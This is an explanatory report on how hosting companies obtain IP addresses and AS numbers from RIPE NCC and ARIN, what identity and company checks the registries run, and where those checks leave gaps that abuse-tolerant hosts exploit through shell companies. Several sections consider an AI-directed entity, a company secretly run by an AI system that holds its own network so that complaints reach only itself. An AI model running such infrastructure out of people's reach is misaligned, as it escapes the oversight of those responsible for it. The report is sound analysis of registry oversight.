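# Becoming a Network Operator: Internet Registry Checks, Shell Companies and AI-Directed Hosting

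## What a network operator needs, and what the registries control

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that carry one another's traffic under private agreements. To take part in its own name, an operator needs IP addresses, which identify the machines on its network, and an autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the network as a whole to other networks. Five regional internet registries hand out these numbers and keep the public record of who holds them, each for its own part of the world. RIPE NCC, an association under Dutch law, covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. ARIN covers the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean.

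Before a registry issues anything, its staff carry out due diligence, checking that the applicant exists, that the person signing has authority to sign for it, and that it is not under sanctions. Ordinary hosting companies pass these checks. Some companies that rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints have passed them too, often with the help of shell companies, which have little business of their own and sign contracts for someone else. A company run by an AI system would face the same checks.

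### One host, one prefix, two providers

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers between 0 and 255. IPv4 is the older kind of address and still the one that matters most to a host. A prefix is a block of consecutive addresses that share their first bits, and it is labelled with a slash and the number of shared bits. Addresses in a /24 share their first 24 bits and differ in the other 8, so the block holds 2^8 = 256 addresses. A lower number means a bigger block, so a /22 holds 1,024 addresses and a /16 holds 65,536.

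A small hosting company might have the prefix 203.0.113.0/24 and the ASN 64500, both reserved for examples. It keeps a rack of servers in a data centre and pays two larger networks, its upstream providers, to carry its traffic to everyone else. Their ASNs are 64501 and 64502. The company's network is an autonomous system, which ARIN's *Requesting IP Addresses or ASNs* defines as a group of prefixes with "a single, clearly defined routing policy". Because two providers announce its prefix, ARIN would also call it multihomed.

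Other networks learn how to reach the prefix through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). According to IETF's *BGP-4* (2026), a draft revision of the standard by the body that writes the internet's technical rules, networks use BGP to tell each other which prefixes they can reach and which autonomous systems that information has passed through. The company's router announces the /24 to both providers with the list "64500". Each provider adds its own number before passing the announcement on, so the lists become "64501 64500" and "64502 64500". A distant network may receive both routes. It discards any route whose list already contains its own number, since that route would send traffic in a circle, and chooses among the rest by its own commercial preference or, failing that, usually by the shorter list.

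If the first provider drops the company over an unpaid bill or abuse, it withdraws its announcement, and traffic soon shifts to the second. If the second drops the company too, nobody can reach the 256 addresses, although the registry still lists the company as their holder. A network can also announce addresses it isn't registered to hold, because a router accepts whatever a neighbour announces unless its operator has set up filters. Careful providers first check a customer's announcement against the registry's records, but the protocol doesn't require this.

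The /24 in the example is also about the smallest block a host can work with. CircleID's *IPv4 Market in H1 2026* (2026) describes it as the practical minimum for routing in many deployments, and it was the most traded size, at about 30% of deals. The minimum is a convention among operators. In *"Tactical" /24 announcements*, a thread on a North American operators' mailing list, one contributor who had been annoyed by the rule for years searched for its origin and found only best-practice documents.

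### Why addresses cost money

The five registries get their numbers from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the global pool. ARIN's *Number Resource Policy Manual* (2026) describes how IANA gives numbers only to the registries, which pass them to local internet registries (LIRs) and directly to end users, organisations that use the numbers only in their own networks. LIRs are mostly internet providers and hosting companies, and they hand addresses on to their customers. RIPE NCC calls its members LIRs. A non-member can still hold an ASN or addresses there through a sponsoring LIR. De Wit, writing for the registry in *RIPE NCC Response on KYC challenges and beIN article*, explained that RIPE NCC then has a contract only with the sponsor. The sponsor is also responsible for checking who the holder is.

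IANA's central pool of IPv4 addresses is effectively empty. IPv4's 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion addresses, some of which are reserved for special uses. Organisations held 3.687 billion at the end of 2025, according to *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), an annual count from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry. IANA has had three /24s left for the past 13 years, and nobody can use them because an equal split among the five regional registries would give each 153.6 addresses. At the end of 2025, RIPE NCC had 1,536 addresses available and ARIN had 66,560. A newcomer who wants IPv4 addresses from ARIN joins a waiting list, gets at most a /22, and generally may not transfer it for five years.

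Most home and office devices share public IPv4 addresses, and APNIC estimates that some 30 billion devices use about 3 billion addresses this way. Sharing works well for devices that start connections, but a hosting company has less room to economise because it rents out servers, which need a public address where strangers can contact them. The newer IPv6 has plenty of addresses, but the share of Google's users connecting over it had only just reached half in March 2026, according to Ipregistry's *The IPv4 Market at Mid-2026* (2026). A host with no IPv4 addresses would be out of reach for much of the other half.

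The registries let holders transfer addresses to one another and record the change. In 2025 about 33 million addresses moved this way, two thirds of them to holders under RIPE NCC. Prices rose from below $10 an address before 2016 to between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021, then fell. CircleID's *October 2026 IPv4 Market Report* (2026) puts small blocks at about $24.20 an address. The figure comes from IPv4.Global, a broker that benefits when prices hold up, but it is close to other recent figures. At that price the example company's /24 would cost roughly $6,200. Leasing is cheaper at the start. Ipregistry quotes about $0.59 per address per month, which comes to some $150 a month for a /24. At those rates, buying becomes cheaper after about three and a half years, so a host that expects to use up its addresses in a few months would spend less by leasing.

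### The ladder of independence

Hosting businesses differ in how much of this they own, from a customer who owns nothing to a firm that owns even the building. How much they own affects who receives the complaint when a server sends out malware and who can shut the operator down.

| The operator | Who receives complaints first | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a server | The hosting company | The hosting company |
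| Resells someone else's servers | The owner of the servers, who forwards them | The owner of the servers |
| Uses leased addresses | Whoever the registry record names, often the address holder or a broker | The address holder, the data centre, the upstream providers |
| Holds its own ASN and addresses | The operator itself | The data centre, the upstream providers |
| Owns the building as well | The operator itself | The upstream providers |

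Police and courts can act at every level, if the operator or its equipment is within their reach.

The registries usually have no record of a person who rents one server. ARIN requires a provider to register a customer only if the customer receives a /29 (eight addresses) or more, so anyone who looks up a single rented address will find the hosting company, which can suspend the account. If the server is rented through a reseller, its owner depends on the reseller to know who the customer is. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, reports that hosts serving criminals increasingly resell infrastructure stolen or leased from legitimate providers, who may not know about it.

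Leasing addresses gives an operator more flexibility and makes registry records less clear. In *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, written for Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware and publishes blocklists, Arnold (2025) reports that some address brokers keep registry data so poorly that outsiders can see neither the customer nor the broker. When a broker takes its addresses back, the host rents others and keeps operating.

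An operator with its own ASN and addresses appears in the register under its own name, with its own abuse contact, so complaints about the operator go to the operator. ARIN e-mails these contacts once a year and gives them 60 days to confirm their details, but this only checks that the details are correct. Someone who confirms them promptly and deletes every complaint will pass. Other networks can refuse traffic from the whole ASN, but according to CISA, a criminal host can get a new ASN from a registry in two to five business days and move its old address ranges to it.

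Some of the worst hosts have taken control of as much of their own infrastructure as they could. Arnold describes a long-running Dutch host whose own people owned and ran the data centre, with addresses directly from RIPE NCC and connections to several of the largest carriers. But a data centre is hard to move, and after a raid in 2020 the host largely cleared its network of malware and phishing. In Spamhaus's assessment, it has since kept to material such as pirated content, which attracts less attention.

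Most of the abuse-tolerant hosts that Spamhaus now tracks spread the parts among separate companies instead, though Arnold gives no count. Arnold's second example, a now defunct host, kept its servers in someone else's Dutch data centre, leased addresses from several brokers, bought connectivity through the data centre's reseller services, and signed contracts through a throwaway US shell company with anonymous directors. Anyone who complained about a host like this could be sent from one company to another. The data centre pointed to its customer, the customer pointed to the owner of the servers, and the owner knew the offending client only by an e-mail address and a crypto wallet. The upstream provider replied that it only routes packets. Each company could have switched off part of the operation but had a reason to leave that to another.

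The ladder therefore ranks operators by how much they own, which is a poor guide to how hard a host is to remove. It does show which operators a registry deals with. A registry deals, directly or through a sponsoring LIR, with operators on the top two rungs and with those on leased addresses who have their own ASN. It has no dealings with someone who rents or resells servers.

### Registering numbers and carrying traffic

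Even when the registry knows who the operator is, it cannot switch off the operator's network. *Illegal Content Online* (Stafyla, 2024) explained RIPE NCC's position to an anti-abuse working group while European officials and rights holders were looking for ways to stop pirated sports broadcasts, and some in the industry wanted RIPE NCC to take on more obligations. RIPE NCC registers numbers and maintains the record, but it provides no connectivity. It neither controls nor is responsible for what members do with their numbers, as long as they follow its policies and procedures. No RIPE policy specifies what kind of content may be hosted at a registered address. If a member breaches its contract, RIPE NCC can act against the member's numbers or end the agreement. It also obeys binding court orders.

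Stafyla also argued that taking numbers away would be a poor remedy for illegal content, because the material stays on its server, other networks can still choose to carry the route, and everyone else in the same address range suffers. The harm to others is a strong objection when a large provider has one bad customer. It is much weaker when nearly all of a host's customers are criminals, which is when people most want a registry to act.

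ARIN warns applicants in its policy manual that an allocation "in no way guarantees" that any network will route the addresses. RIPE NCC's *Reporting Procedure* places spam and phishing from other people's networks outside the registry's responsibilities. According to de Wit, the registry's database records only who is responsible for internet numbers and holds nothing on individual users or website content.

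### The abuse-tolerant host and the AI-directed entity

An abuse-tolerant host, or bulletproof host, is a hosting provider that ignores abuse complaints and police inquiries. Definitions differ on intent. CISA and its partners define such a host as one that "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases infrastructure to cybercriminals. Spamhaus also includes hosts that tacitly refuse to disconnect customers who spam or commit cybercrime, so a host that ignores complaints can qualify even if it never advertises to criminals.

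An AI-directed entity is a company or account whose decisions an AI system makes, whether or not any human knows this. It might sell hosting to others, or it might run a network only to keep its own software online. In the second case, the CISA definition would miss it because it leases nothing to anyone, but the simpler test of whether an operator ignores complaints and inquiries would still work. When the AI system runs on a rented server, complaints about it go to a hosting company that can shut it down. Once the entity holds its own ASN and addresses, those complaints go to the AI system itself.

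Whether due diligence could stop such an entity from becoming an abuse-tolerant host depends partly on whether checks of a company's existence, signatory and sanctions status would reveal who, or what, makes its decisions. It also depends on how much a refusal would hinder the entity, because it could still rent servers and lease addresses from businesses that may ask for much less information than a registry does.

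## Who may register: identity and company checks at RIPE NCC and ARIN

A registry signs a contract with each operator it deals with directly, and much of its due diligence is checking that the other party is real. For example, the sole director of a hosting company may want it to have its own ASN and addresses. At RIPE NCC, the director applies for membership or finds a sponsoring LIR. At ARIN, the director first needs an Org ID, which is ARIN's record of an organisation. Both registries check that the company exists and that the director is authorised to sign for it. RIPE NCC runs much the same automated checks on everybody, while ARIN does a fairly light review of most applicants and asks about one in seven to appear on a video call.

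### The papers RIPE NCC asks for

RIPE NCC (2025) counted 20,072 members in November 2025. Under the admission rules that RIPE NCC (2026) published in July 2026, companies and individuals can hold numbers if they have signed an agreement with RIPE NCC or a sponsoring LIR. RIPE NCC assumes that anyone who signs intends to request numbers, so it checks them at signing rather than at the first request.

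The one-director company would normally prove its existence with a recent extract from the national trade register. An organisation that is not in such a register can cite the law that established it. The director gives their name and position, and RIPE NCC may ask for official documents to confirm these. If it has doubts, it can ask for more documents, make inquiries with third parties or require a notary to certify a document. It can also require certification when a document cannot be found or verified in official public sources.

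RIPE NCC requires only a signatory's name and position, and its stated aim is "a degree of certainty" that the person may represent the company. How closely to check is therefore mostly up to its staff, who can approve a well-known telecoms operator with little scrutiny and question an unknown company more closely. Outsiders can't tell from the rules how thoroughly RIPE NCC checked any particular member.

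Individual applicants prove their identity with a passport or identity card. In countries that issue no official identity card, such as the UK, RIPE NCC can accept a photo driving licence, a birth certificate or a notary's declaration that the person exists.

RIPE NCC does not sign contracts with partnerships and firms that the law doesn't separate from their owners, because it wants legal certainty about who holds the numbers and who would take them over. One of the partners can sign instead and add the firm's name after "trading as". So every contract is with either a person who has shown identity papers or an organisation that some state has recognised.

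RIPE NCC leaves it to states to recognise companies and tries not to judge the states themselves. If two widely recognised states claim the area where a company sits, it may accept papers from whichever one the applicant chooses. In a territory that has declared itself independent, it may accept the local authorities' papers together with extra documents, such as the articles of incorporation and proof of the representative's identity. This is reasonable for an association with members from countries in conflict with each other, but it means a company registry extract is only as informative as the register it comes from. Where a state lets anyone form a company in an afternoon without asking who is behind it, a genuine extract proves little more than that the company exists.

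RIPE NCC reports fraudulent documents to the authorities and refuses applications from the people involved for five years from the date of submission. A former member whose contract RIPE NCC ended over false or repeatedly incorrect data must also wait five years from the end of the contract before reapplying. The ban ends early if the authorities drop the charges or a court acquits the applicant.

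### What the outside services compare

RIPE NCC's first round of checks covers existence, authority, sanctions and whether the applicant can pay the membership fee, according to *KYC at the RIPE NCC* by de Wit, the chief registry officer. KYC, or "know your customer", is the banking term for finding out who a client is before doing business. De Wit explains that RIPE NCC buys most of this information from specialised companies because a firm the size of Dun & Bradstreet has far more people working on company records than a registry could employ.

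iDenfy, a Lithuanian company, checks identity documents for RIPE NCC with AI and biometric software. Before RIPE NCC hired it, staff sent only suspicious-looking documents, of which there were many, to outside specialists. Some applicants had used the face of a well-known celebrity, Victolla Silveira recalled in *Using Third Parties to Automate Our Due Diligence*, but other forgeries were very sophisticated. The old method could miss the best forgeries because they didn't look suspicious. Now anyone who has to show an ID uploads it to iDenfy, which passes on the details RIPE NCC needs for its records and deletes the document within 14 days.

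A pass from iDenfy means that the identity document is genuine and belongs to the person using it. It does not show whether that person runs the company, so someone paid to lend their name to a company can pass with their own passport.

RIPE NCC checks companies against national registers and the records of Altares Dun & Bradstreet, a supplier of business information. It compares details such as the company's address, registration number and director's name. If Dun & Bradstreet has no record of a company, it usually looks the company up and adds it. If that fails, it may contact the company, with the company's permission. A company can decline, but Victolla Silveira warned that RIPE NCC might then be unable to verify it, and RIPE NCC cannot approve a request without the check.

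Checking an applicant's details against chamber of commerce and Dun & Bradstreet records should catch someone who invents a company or uses a real company's name with the wrong address. It is less effective against a new shell company, whose records will agree because whoever set it up filled in the forms properly. Some of Dun & Bradstreet's information also comes from chamber of commerce records, so comparing the two may only check an official record against a copy of itself.

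Dun & Bradstreet's information is then compared with a Dow Jones database of sanctioned people and organisations worldwide, politicians and others in exposed positions, and other parties Dow Jones considers high-risk. Dow Jones also researches which companies and people have links to each sanctioned party. As a Dutch association, RIPE NCC must obey Dutch and EU sanctions. Its current rules require it to screen every party that signs and, for companies, the authorised representatives. Victolla Silveira described a wider search that covered a member's entire board and all its shareholders, whether people or companies.

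That wider search is the closest RIPE NCC comes to asking who owns an applicant, but it works by matching names against a list. If a shareholder isn't on the list, nobody asks whether the shares belong to someone else. A sanctioned person who controls the company through a friend may not turn up unless Dow Jones has already found the connection.

The comparisons continue after a member joins. RIPE NCC learns from Dun & Bradstreet's data when a member's name, address or registration number changes, and from Dow Jones's data when a member is added to a sanctions list. It also arranges calls with members, mostly those it hasn't heard from for a while, to go through their details. It completed 275 of these calls, known as assisted registry checks, in October 2025. At that rate, it would need about six years to speak to every member once.

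### Applying through a sponsor

The director could sign with a sponsoring LIR instead of becoming a RIPE NCC member, which is a common route. When RIPE NCC began publishing company numbers in 2026, it had them for about 18,000 members and 14,000 sponsored organisations, so about 44% of the companies listed had come through a sponsor.

The sponsor must still send RIPE NCC the signed agreement and proof that the customer exists. If something looks wrong, RIPE NCC can contact the person who appears to have signed the agreement. According to de Wit, it also checks sponsored customers against the same outside databases as members. A nonexistent sponsored company should therefore fail in the same way as a nonexistent member.

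Here the sponsor is responsible for knowing the customer. De Wit writes that the sponsor should follow the same principles as RIPE NCC, but that "there is no formal policy (yet)" to make sure it does, and he would like more formal requirements. RIPE NCC receives similar paperwork whether the sponsor has met the customer, run its servers for years and knows exactly what it does, or has done little more than forward two documents and collect a fee.

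A sponsor can drop a customer, which could matter a great deal if done with care. Since late 2025, RIPE NCC has offered an automated form that lets LIRs immediately end their sponsorship of independently held addresses. RIPE NCC introduced the form to reduce errors and ease the year-end rush, when many LIRs tidy up their accounts. The form helps a sponsor that has discovered a problem with a customer, but nothing obliges the sponsor to look for problems.

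### The company number in the public database

The RIPE Database, the public register, shows the legal name and country of each network's holder. These are often not enough to identify a company, because several can have the same or nearly the same name, especially in countries where regional offices keep the company registers. Since 30 April 2026, entries have also included the holder's official company registration number in a field called "reg-nr", as RIPE NCC's *Making Resource Holders Easier to Identify* announced.

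Marco Schmidt, who manages registration services at RIPE NCC, wrote in the proposal for the new field that RIPE NCC already had company numbers for about 99% of the holders that are legal entities. Leo (2025) quoted the proposal with approval on a RIPE mailing list. In an article with the same title as the notice, Schmidt reported that more than 32,000 entries, from more than 130 economies, now have a company number. Anyone can still create an organisation entry in the database, but the company number appears only once RIPE NCC has verified the organisation and linked it to Internet number resources that RIPE NCC manages.

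A reader can use the number and the country code to find the right company in the right national register and see whatever that register makes public, which in some countries includes directors and past addresses. This helps anyone tracing an abuse-tolerant host to tell apart companies with similar names. Schmidt admits that staff typed in many of the numbers by hand over the years and that mistakes may remain. RIPE NCC decided against linking directly to the national registers for now, because they differ widely and their web addresses can change.

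The new field shows "Not applicable" for individuals, sole traders and some public bodies, mostly for privacy, so it does not make an operator who registers as an individual easier to trace. A shell company has a valid registration number like any other company, but the number identifies only the shell unless the national register names the person behind it.

Some members of the RIPE community opposed the idea from the start. Guba argued that the database should remain a tool for technical coordination, and that making it an authoritative directory of companies would invite political pressure, regulatory targeting and attempts at censorship. The worry is plausible, since the region includes several authoritarian states. But the database already gave the holder's legal name and country, which were enough for a government to find a company in its own territory. The registration number mostly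 helps people elsewhere who have no authority to demand information, such as a security researcher trying to work out which of three companies with the same name is announcing a prefix full of malware.

### The Org ID at ARIN

If the same director now wants numbers from ARIN, the company must be an active business entity legally formed within ARIN's region. ARIN's guide *Organization Identifiers (Org IDs)* describes this requirement as a longstanding business practice. A Dutch company would not qualify, but one the Dutch director has formed in Delaware may well qualify, since the requirement concerns where the company was formed rather than where the director lives.

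The director opens an account on ARIN's website and sets up a point of contact, the person or role others can write to about the network. The director then enters the company's registered name and address and pays a fee. ARIN's staff respond within two business days. They may ask for documents showing that the company is an active legal entity, and Canadian applicants must always give a tax identification number. Before ARIN approves the Org ID, the company signs ARIN's standard contract, the Registration Services Agreement, under the same legal name given in the request. Only an authorised contact of the organisation may apply.

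Until March 2021, an organisation could have an Org ID before signing any agreement, according to ARIN's *Enhancements To Organization Create/Organization Recovery Process* (2021). Requiring the signature earlier gives ARIN a contract and a named signatory from the beginning.

ARIN focuses on checking the company's legal standing, and its guide describes no screening against sanctions lists. As an American organisation, ARIN must obey US sanctions law, so it presumably has some way of complying.

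RIPE NCC will sign an agreement with an individual, but ARIN will do so only if the person applies as a business. ARIN's *Requesting Internet Number Resources as an Individual Business Entity* lists the forms this can take, from a sole proprietor working under their own name to a company with a single owner. ARIN may ask for a business licence, a tax number or whatever else local law provides.

It can be hard to document a business that the law doesn't require to register. On ARIN's policy mailing list in April 2025, Paul McNary recalled having tried to get numbers about 12 years earlier as a sole proprietor in Missouri. The state did not then require such businesses to register with the Secretary of State, who keeps its company records, but ARIN wanted to find the business in that official's database. McNary had held state tax registrations for 20 years, but ARIN did not accept them as sufficient.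 In the same thread, however, Hamel (2025), in *distributing resources for individuals*, reported holding numbers from ARIN under a personal legal name in California, with the approval of ARIN's legal team.

John Curran, ARIN's president, defended the rule in the thread that Hamel took part in. He said that when ARIN began in 1997 it inherited a system that had always issued numbers to organisations, and that a company serving only businesses often falls under different consumer, tax and regulatory law from one serving the public. He also pointed out that registering a trade name in Missouri costs $7 every five years, and asked what the obstacle had been. That is a good answer to McNary's complaint, but a fee that low also means the business requirement does little to keep out a determined fraudster, though it does stop an honest network engineer who never saw the need for a trade name. Preston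 Ursini argued in the thread that a copy of the signatory's government ID would do more against fraud than a business licence. Curran replied that fraud concerns hadn't driven the discussion, and that ARIN already checked government ID in several situations.

### Flagged requests and the video call

ARIN had begun checking ID on video a little earlier, for a different reason. In October 2024 it locked the online accounts of users who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and it then had to check whether each person asking to unlock an account was its real owner. A security question seemed too weak, so ARIN (2024) told account holders to expect a video conference, a request for government photo ID and possibly further questions. By April 2025 staff had unlocked accounts for 423 people this way. Lisa Liedel of Registration Services told members that people trying to take over someone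 else's account did not want to join the call (ARIN, 2025).

In February 2025 ARIN extended the idea to new organisations. BTW Media's *ARIN adds video verification for new Org ID requests* reported that requesters "may be required" to join a live call, though most never do. Registration Services analysts look at every Org ID request first. Requests that meet certain criteria, either on arrival or during the analyst's work, go to a new team called Registry Integrity and Oversight. *Safeguarding Registry Integrity* (Sweeting, 2025) gave the team's size as three people.

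The ARIN team, managed by Reese Radcliffe, looks for further information about the company and then invites the applicant to a call. According to Radcliffe's April 2025 slides, *Registry Integrity and Oversight*, the call is meant to confirm the person's identity, their authority and the organisation's legitimacy before anybody signs the agreement, and photo ID is compulsory. BTW Media's *Digital identity requirements at the registry gate* adds that ARIN wanted the call to include both the person who had submitted the request and the person who would sign the agreement. If these are different people, staff can at least find out whether the signatory knows what the other has requested.

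ARIN describes its criteria only as signs of concern about accuracy or compliance, which is understandable, since applicants could use a detailed list to avoid raising suspicion. One publicly known concern is the increase Sweeting reported in requests from companies that use registered agents and want IPv4 addresses. A registered agent is a firm that accepts official mail for a company in the state where it is legally formed. American companies commonly use them, and a company without its own office in that state usually needs one. An agent's address on the form is therefore almost no evidence of whether the applicant is honest, but it does leave ARIN with an address where nobody who runs the company works.

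The team invites everyone whose request reaches it to a call. According to the transcript of ARIN's April 2026 meeting (ARIN, 2026), Radcliffe said that staff also use the call to learn about the business and how it plans to use the numbers, and that AI had begun to make it harder to be sure who is on the other end. ARIN's written guide to Org IDs doesn't include these questions about the business, so only flagged applicants are asked them.

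### The 2025 figures

ARIN received about 240 Org ID requests a month in 2025 and passed about 35 of them to its RIO team, according to Radcliffe's *Registry Integrity and Oversight (RIO)*. The team closed 29% of those because the applicant had abandoned them, and 42% came from people outside ARIN's region who said they were expanding into it.

ARIN asks roughly 15% of applicants (35 of 240 a month) to join a video call. Of those, 29% drop out at this point, or about 4% of all applicants. Over a year, that comes to about 2,900 requests, 420 invitations to a call and 120 dropouts. Nobody at ARIN sees the faces of the other 85%, whether or not they get an Org ID.

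Radcliffe told the April 2026 meeting that about 30% of the people the team works with decline the call or stop answering, and added, "I'm viewing that as a win." Radcliffe thought the team was stopping people ARIN would probably have approved in the past. Some of them surely had bad intentions, but ARIN's published figures don't show how many.

An honest applicant might give up for several reasons. The person may dislike showing a passport to strangers on Zoom, live eight time zones away, or have found that leasing a few addresses is quicker. A foreign company might learn during the exchange that most of what it planned to do with the numbers falls outside ARIN's rules, and drop the idea. Other applicants may simply be bad at answering e-mail.

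Liedel's experience with locked accounts is better evidence that dishonest people avoid video calls, but it doesn't apply very well to new applicants. The owner of a locked account may hold addresses worth thousands or even millions of dollars and would sit through a ten-minute call to get them back, so a refusal probably means something is wrong. A new applicant stands to lose only the fee and some time, so a small nuisance can put them off. To learn more, ARIN would have to follow up a sample of the abandoned requests and see how many of the companies were fake or came back later under another name.

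The dropout rate was also much lower earlier in the year. By 30 May 2025, Sweeting reported, the team had closed 62 Org ID cases, 58 of them successfully and 4 through abandonment or withdrawal. That is a dropout rate of 6%, against 29% for the whole year. ARIN may have become better at choosing whom to call, or applicants may have heard about the checks. Another possible explanation is that abandoned cases take longer to close, because a case stays open after the applicant stops replying until somebody decides to close it, while an applicant who presents a passport gets an answer soon. On that date 27 cases were still in progress. If 22 of them were later abandoned, the dropout rate for all 89 cases closed or in progress by then would be about 29%.

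The 62 closed cases consisted of 58 successes and 4 abandonments, so the team recorded no refusals in those months, and every applicant who completed the process got an Org ID. If the call worked at all, it seems to have worked as a deterrent, leaving ARIN with few applicants it felt able to turn down.

A call can establish who an applicant is, but it apparently does little to predict what the applicant will do with the numbers. Radcliffe said that staff remind newcomers from outside the region that they must use a minimum amount of their numbers inside it before using them elsewhere, and that all of them acknowledge this on the call. Within two months, about 30% are announcing their numbers outside the region anyway, despite having shown ID and having a properly formed company. Some may have misunderstood the rule. The figure may also include customers who joined before the calls began,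 since ARIN was already quoting it in June 2025, when the calls were only a few months old.

### What neither registry asks for

The table compares RIPE NCC's rules of July 2026 with ARIN's current guide to Org IDs and its practice with flagged requests.

| | RIPE NCC | ARIN |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Register extract or identity papers, compared with outside databases | Proof of legal registration in the region, with more documents on request |
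| Authority to sign | Name and position from everyone, proof on request | Authorised contact from everyone, photo ID and video call if flagged |
| Sanctions | Applicant and representatives, before registration and at later changes | No screening step in the guide, though US sanctions law applies |
| Beneficial owner | Not required | Not required |
| Business purpose | Not required, though staff may ask about the network that will use the numbers | Not required, though staff ask about it on the call |
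| Past abuse | Not a ground for refusal, unless the applicant gave the registry false data | Not part of the Org ID review |

The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the company's papers name someone else. Banks in the EU have to identify that person before they open an account for a company. The registries don't have to, and neither requires the director to say who is really in charge, so they have no particular reason to notice if the director in the example only follows somebody else's instructions. Dun & Bradstreet's data may still include the registered shareholders, and a signatory who knows nothing about the business may reveal that on a video call.

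Both registries pay a little more attention to business purpose, because they have policies on who qualifies for an ASN or addresses, and an applicant may have to describe its network. That description is technical, so a host that plans to ignore every complaint can describe its routers and two upstream providers as accurately as an honest host can.

RIPE NCC's written rules bar for five years a person who lied to the registry, even if that person now applies through a different company. But nothing in the admission rules stops a person whose last hosting company served criminals from applying again with a new company, provided they always gave RIPE NCC correct papers and aren't under sanctions.

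## From registration to a working network: numbers, fees and upstream providers

Once the one-director company has a contract with RIPE NCC or an Org ID at ARIN, it can request IP addresses and an AS number. The registry has already checked who the company is, so its questions at this stage are mostly about the network. The company then needs at least one upstream provider to carry its traffic, and each provider decides how much it wants to know about a new customer.

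### Getting an ASN

Under RIPE NCC's policy, a company can get an ASN only if it needs its own routing policy and its network is "multihomed". A routing policy describes which networks an operator exchanges routes with, which routes it accepts from them and which it announces to them. The example company would state in RIPE Database notation that it accepts every route from 64501 and 64502 and announces only its own /24 to them. With a single provider it would have little use for an ASN, since the provider could announce the /24 under its own number.

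RIPE NCC has trouble enforcing the second condition. *ASN assignment criteria revisited* (2025), a proposal to the open RIPE community, which writes the policies RIPE NCC carries out, estimated that half of RIPE NCC's ASNs don't meet the requirements. Some networks had two providers and later dropped one, and others never had a second. Applicants usually describe a network they haven't built yet, so staff can judge only the plan.

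The rule dates from when ASNs were 16-bit numbers and there were only 65,536 of them. They now have 32 bits, and the registries have given out about 88,400, or 0.002% of the total. The 2025 proposal would therefore have given anyone a first ASN without justification. According to RIPE's *Archived Policy Proposals*, the proposer withdrew it to work on a new one. The replacement, RIPE's *Simplify assignment of first ASN* (2026), would drop the needs check only for a first ASN, and only for a company that already holds a prefix directly from RIPE NCC. A host with only leased addresses would still have to meet the old conditions. The second version, dated 12 October 2026, had reached last call, the final stage for objections.

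ARIN already gives any organisation with an Org ID one ASN on request, and asks for a technical reason only if the organisation wants more.

The multihoming rule was never much of a barrier to abuse-tolerant hosts, which have good reason to want two providers in case one drops them. Making ASNs easier to get could still help them, because a host whose ASN is blocklisted can move to a new one. Bianchi (2026), writing for Spamhaus, asked for another argument to be listed among those against the 2026 proposal, and added that Spamhaus would expand its resources if it had to. RIPE NCC's fee of €50 a year per ASN is unlikely to deter anyone, and even according to the 2025 proposal, it might not prevent requests for hundreds or thousands at a time.

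### IPv6 on request

IPv6 addresses are plentiful, and a company can get them almost as easily as an ASN. A new RIPE NCC member can have up to a /29, which contains 524,288 /48 blocks, the size a single site normally receives. A company that applies through a sponsoring LIR normally gets one /48 for its own network.

ARIN treats a hosting company as an internet service provider because its definition of internet services includes web hosting and server rental. Such a provider gets a /32 of IPv6 addresses unless it asks for a smaller /36 or /40. It can qualify by being eligible for IPv4 addresses, and any provider that has none from ARIN is automatically eligible for a /24. In effect, every new hosting company qualifies for IPv6, though it may wait a long time to receive its IPv4 block. Organisations that use addresses only in their own networks have to show more, such as two upstream providers,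 13 active sites or 2,000 addresses in use within a year.

### Two queues for IPv4

Both registries keep waiting lists for IPv4 addresses and meet requests with addresses recovered from closed, non-paying or fraudulent holders. At RIPE NCC, only an LIR that has never received an IPv4 allocation from the registry can join the list, and it gets a single /24. It must use the addresses on a network with at least one active element in RIPE NCC's region, and one router could meet that requirement. A company that applies through a sponsor isn't an LIR and cannot join.

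In July 2026, 753 LIRs were on RIPE NCC's IPv4 waiting list, and the first in line had waited 454 days. Serving them all would take 192,768 addresses. RIPE NCC had 1,536 at the end of 2025, enough for six LIRs, so a newcomer's wait depends almost entirely on how many addresses other holders give up.

ARIN's IPv4 waiting list offers up to a /22, and applicants can accept a smaller block. ARIN distributes addresses about once a quarter. IPv4.Global's *ARIN Distributes IPv4 Addresses to Over 500 Organizations* (2025) reported that 587 organisations received addresses in October 2025 and 421 remained on the list, the earliest of which had joined in June 2023. ARIN's *IPv4 Waiting List Distribution* (2026) reported 149 filled requests for January, and its April and July notices reported 67 and 307.

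The three rounds of 2026 add up to 523, more than the 421 organisations in the queue the previous October, so many of those organisations had probably received addresses within nine months. ARIN works through the list in order of approval but can fill a request only when it has a block of the right size, so a company that accepts a /24 may be served well before one that will take only a /22. IPv4.Global suggested a wait of 18 to 30 months or more, and Brander Group's *ARIN Waiting List For IPv4 Still Over a Year in 2026* (2026) put it at over a year. Both companies are brokers, which earn money from people who would rather not wait. For a /24, nine months to two years seems a reasonable guess.

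Addresses from the list have been used before. ARIN tells recipients that any poor reputation the blocks had is most likely out of date, but blocklists may take a while to be updated. Each organisation can have only one request on the list at a time. This limit works only if the organisations are real and separate, and in the Micfo fraud one operator invented companies to collect ARIN's addresses.

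### ARIN's reserved block for IPv6 transition

ARIN also holds back a /10, about 4.2 million IPv4 addresses, under section 4.10 of its policy manual. Even a network built on IPv6 needs a few IPv4 addresses, for example to run equipment that translates between IPv4 and IPv6 or name servers that everyone must be able to reach. ARIN gives such networks a /24 from this reserve without the long wait. The applicant must have an immediate IPv6 need that no other allocation would meet, and generally can't receive another block within six months. It must also be using at least 80% of its earlier blocks before it gets another, and it can never transfer any of them.

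The example company could use a section 4.10 block for its own translators but not to give each customer an IPv4 address. Radcliffe lists four ways holders misuse these blocks: announcing them outside ARIN's region, passing them to customers, leasing them out, and announcing them without announcing any IPv6.

Leasing is tempting because, at Ipregistry's rate of $0.59 per address per month, a /24 brings in about $1,800 a year, while a holder with nothing larger pays ARIN $275. The ban on transfers stops the holder from selling the block but doesn't prevent leasing.

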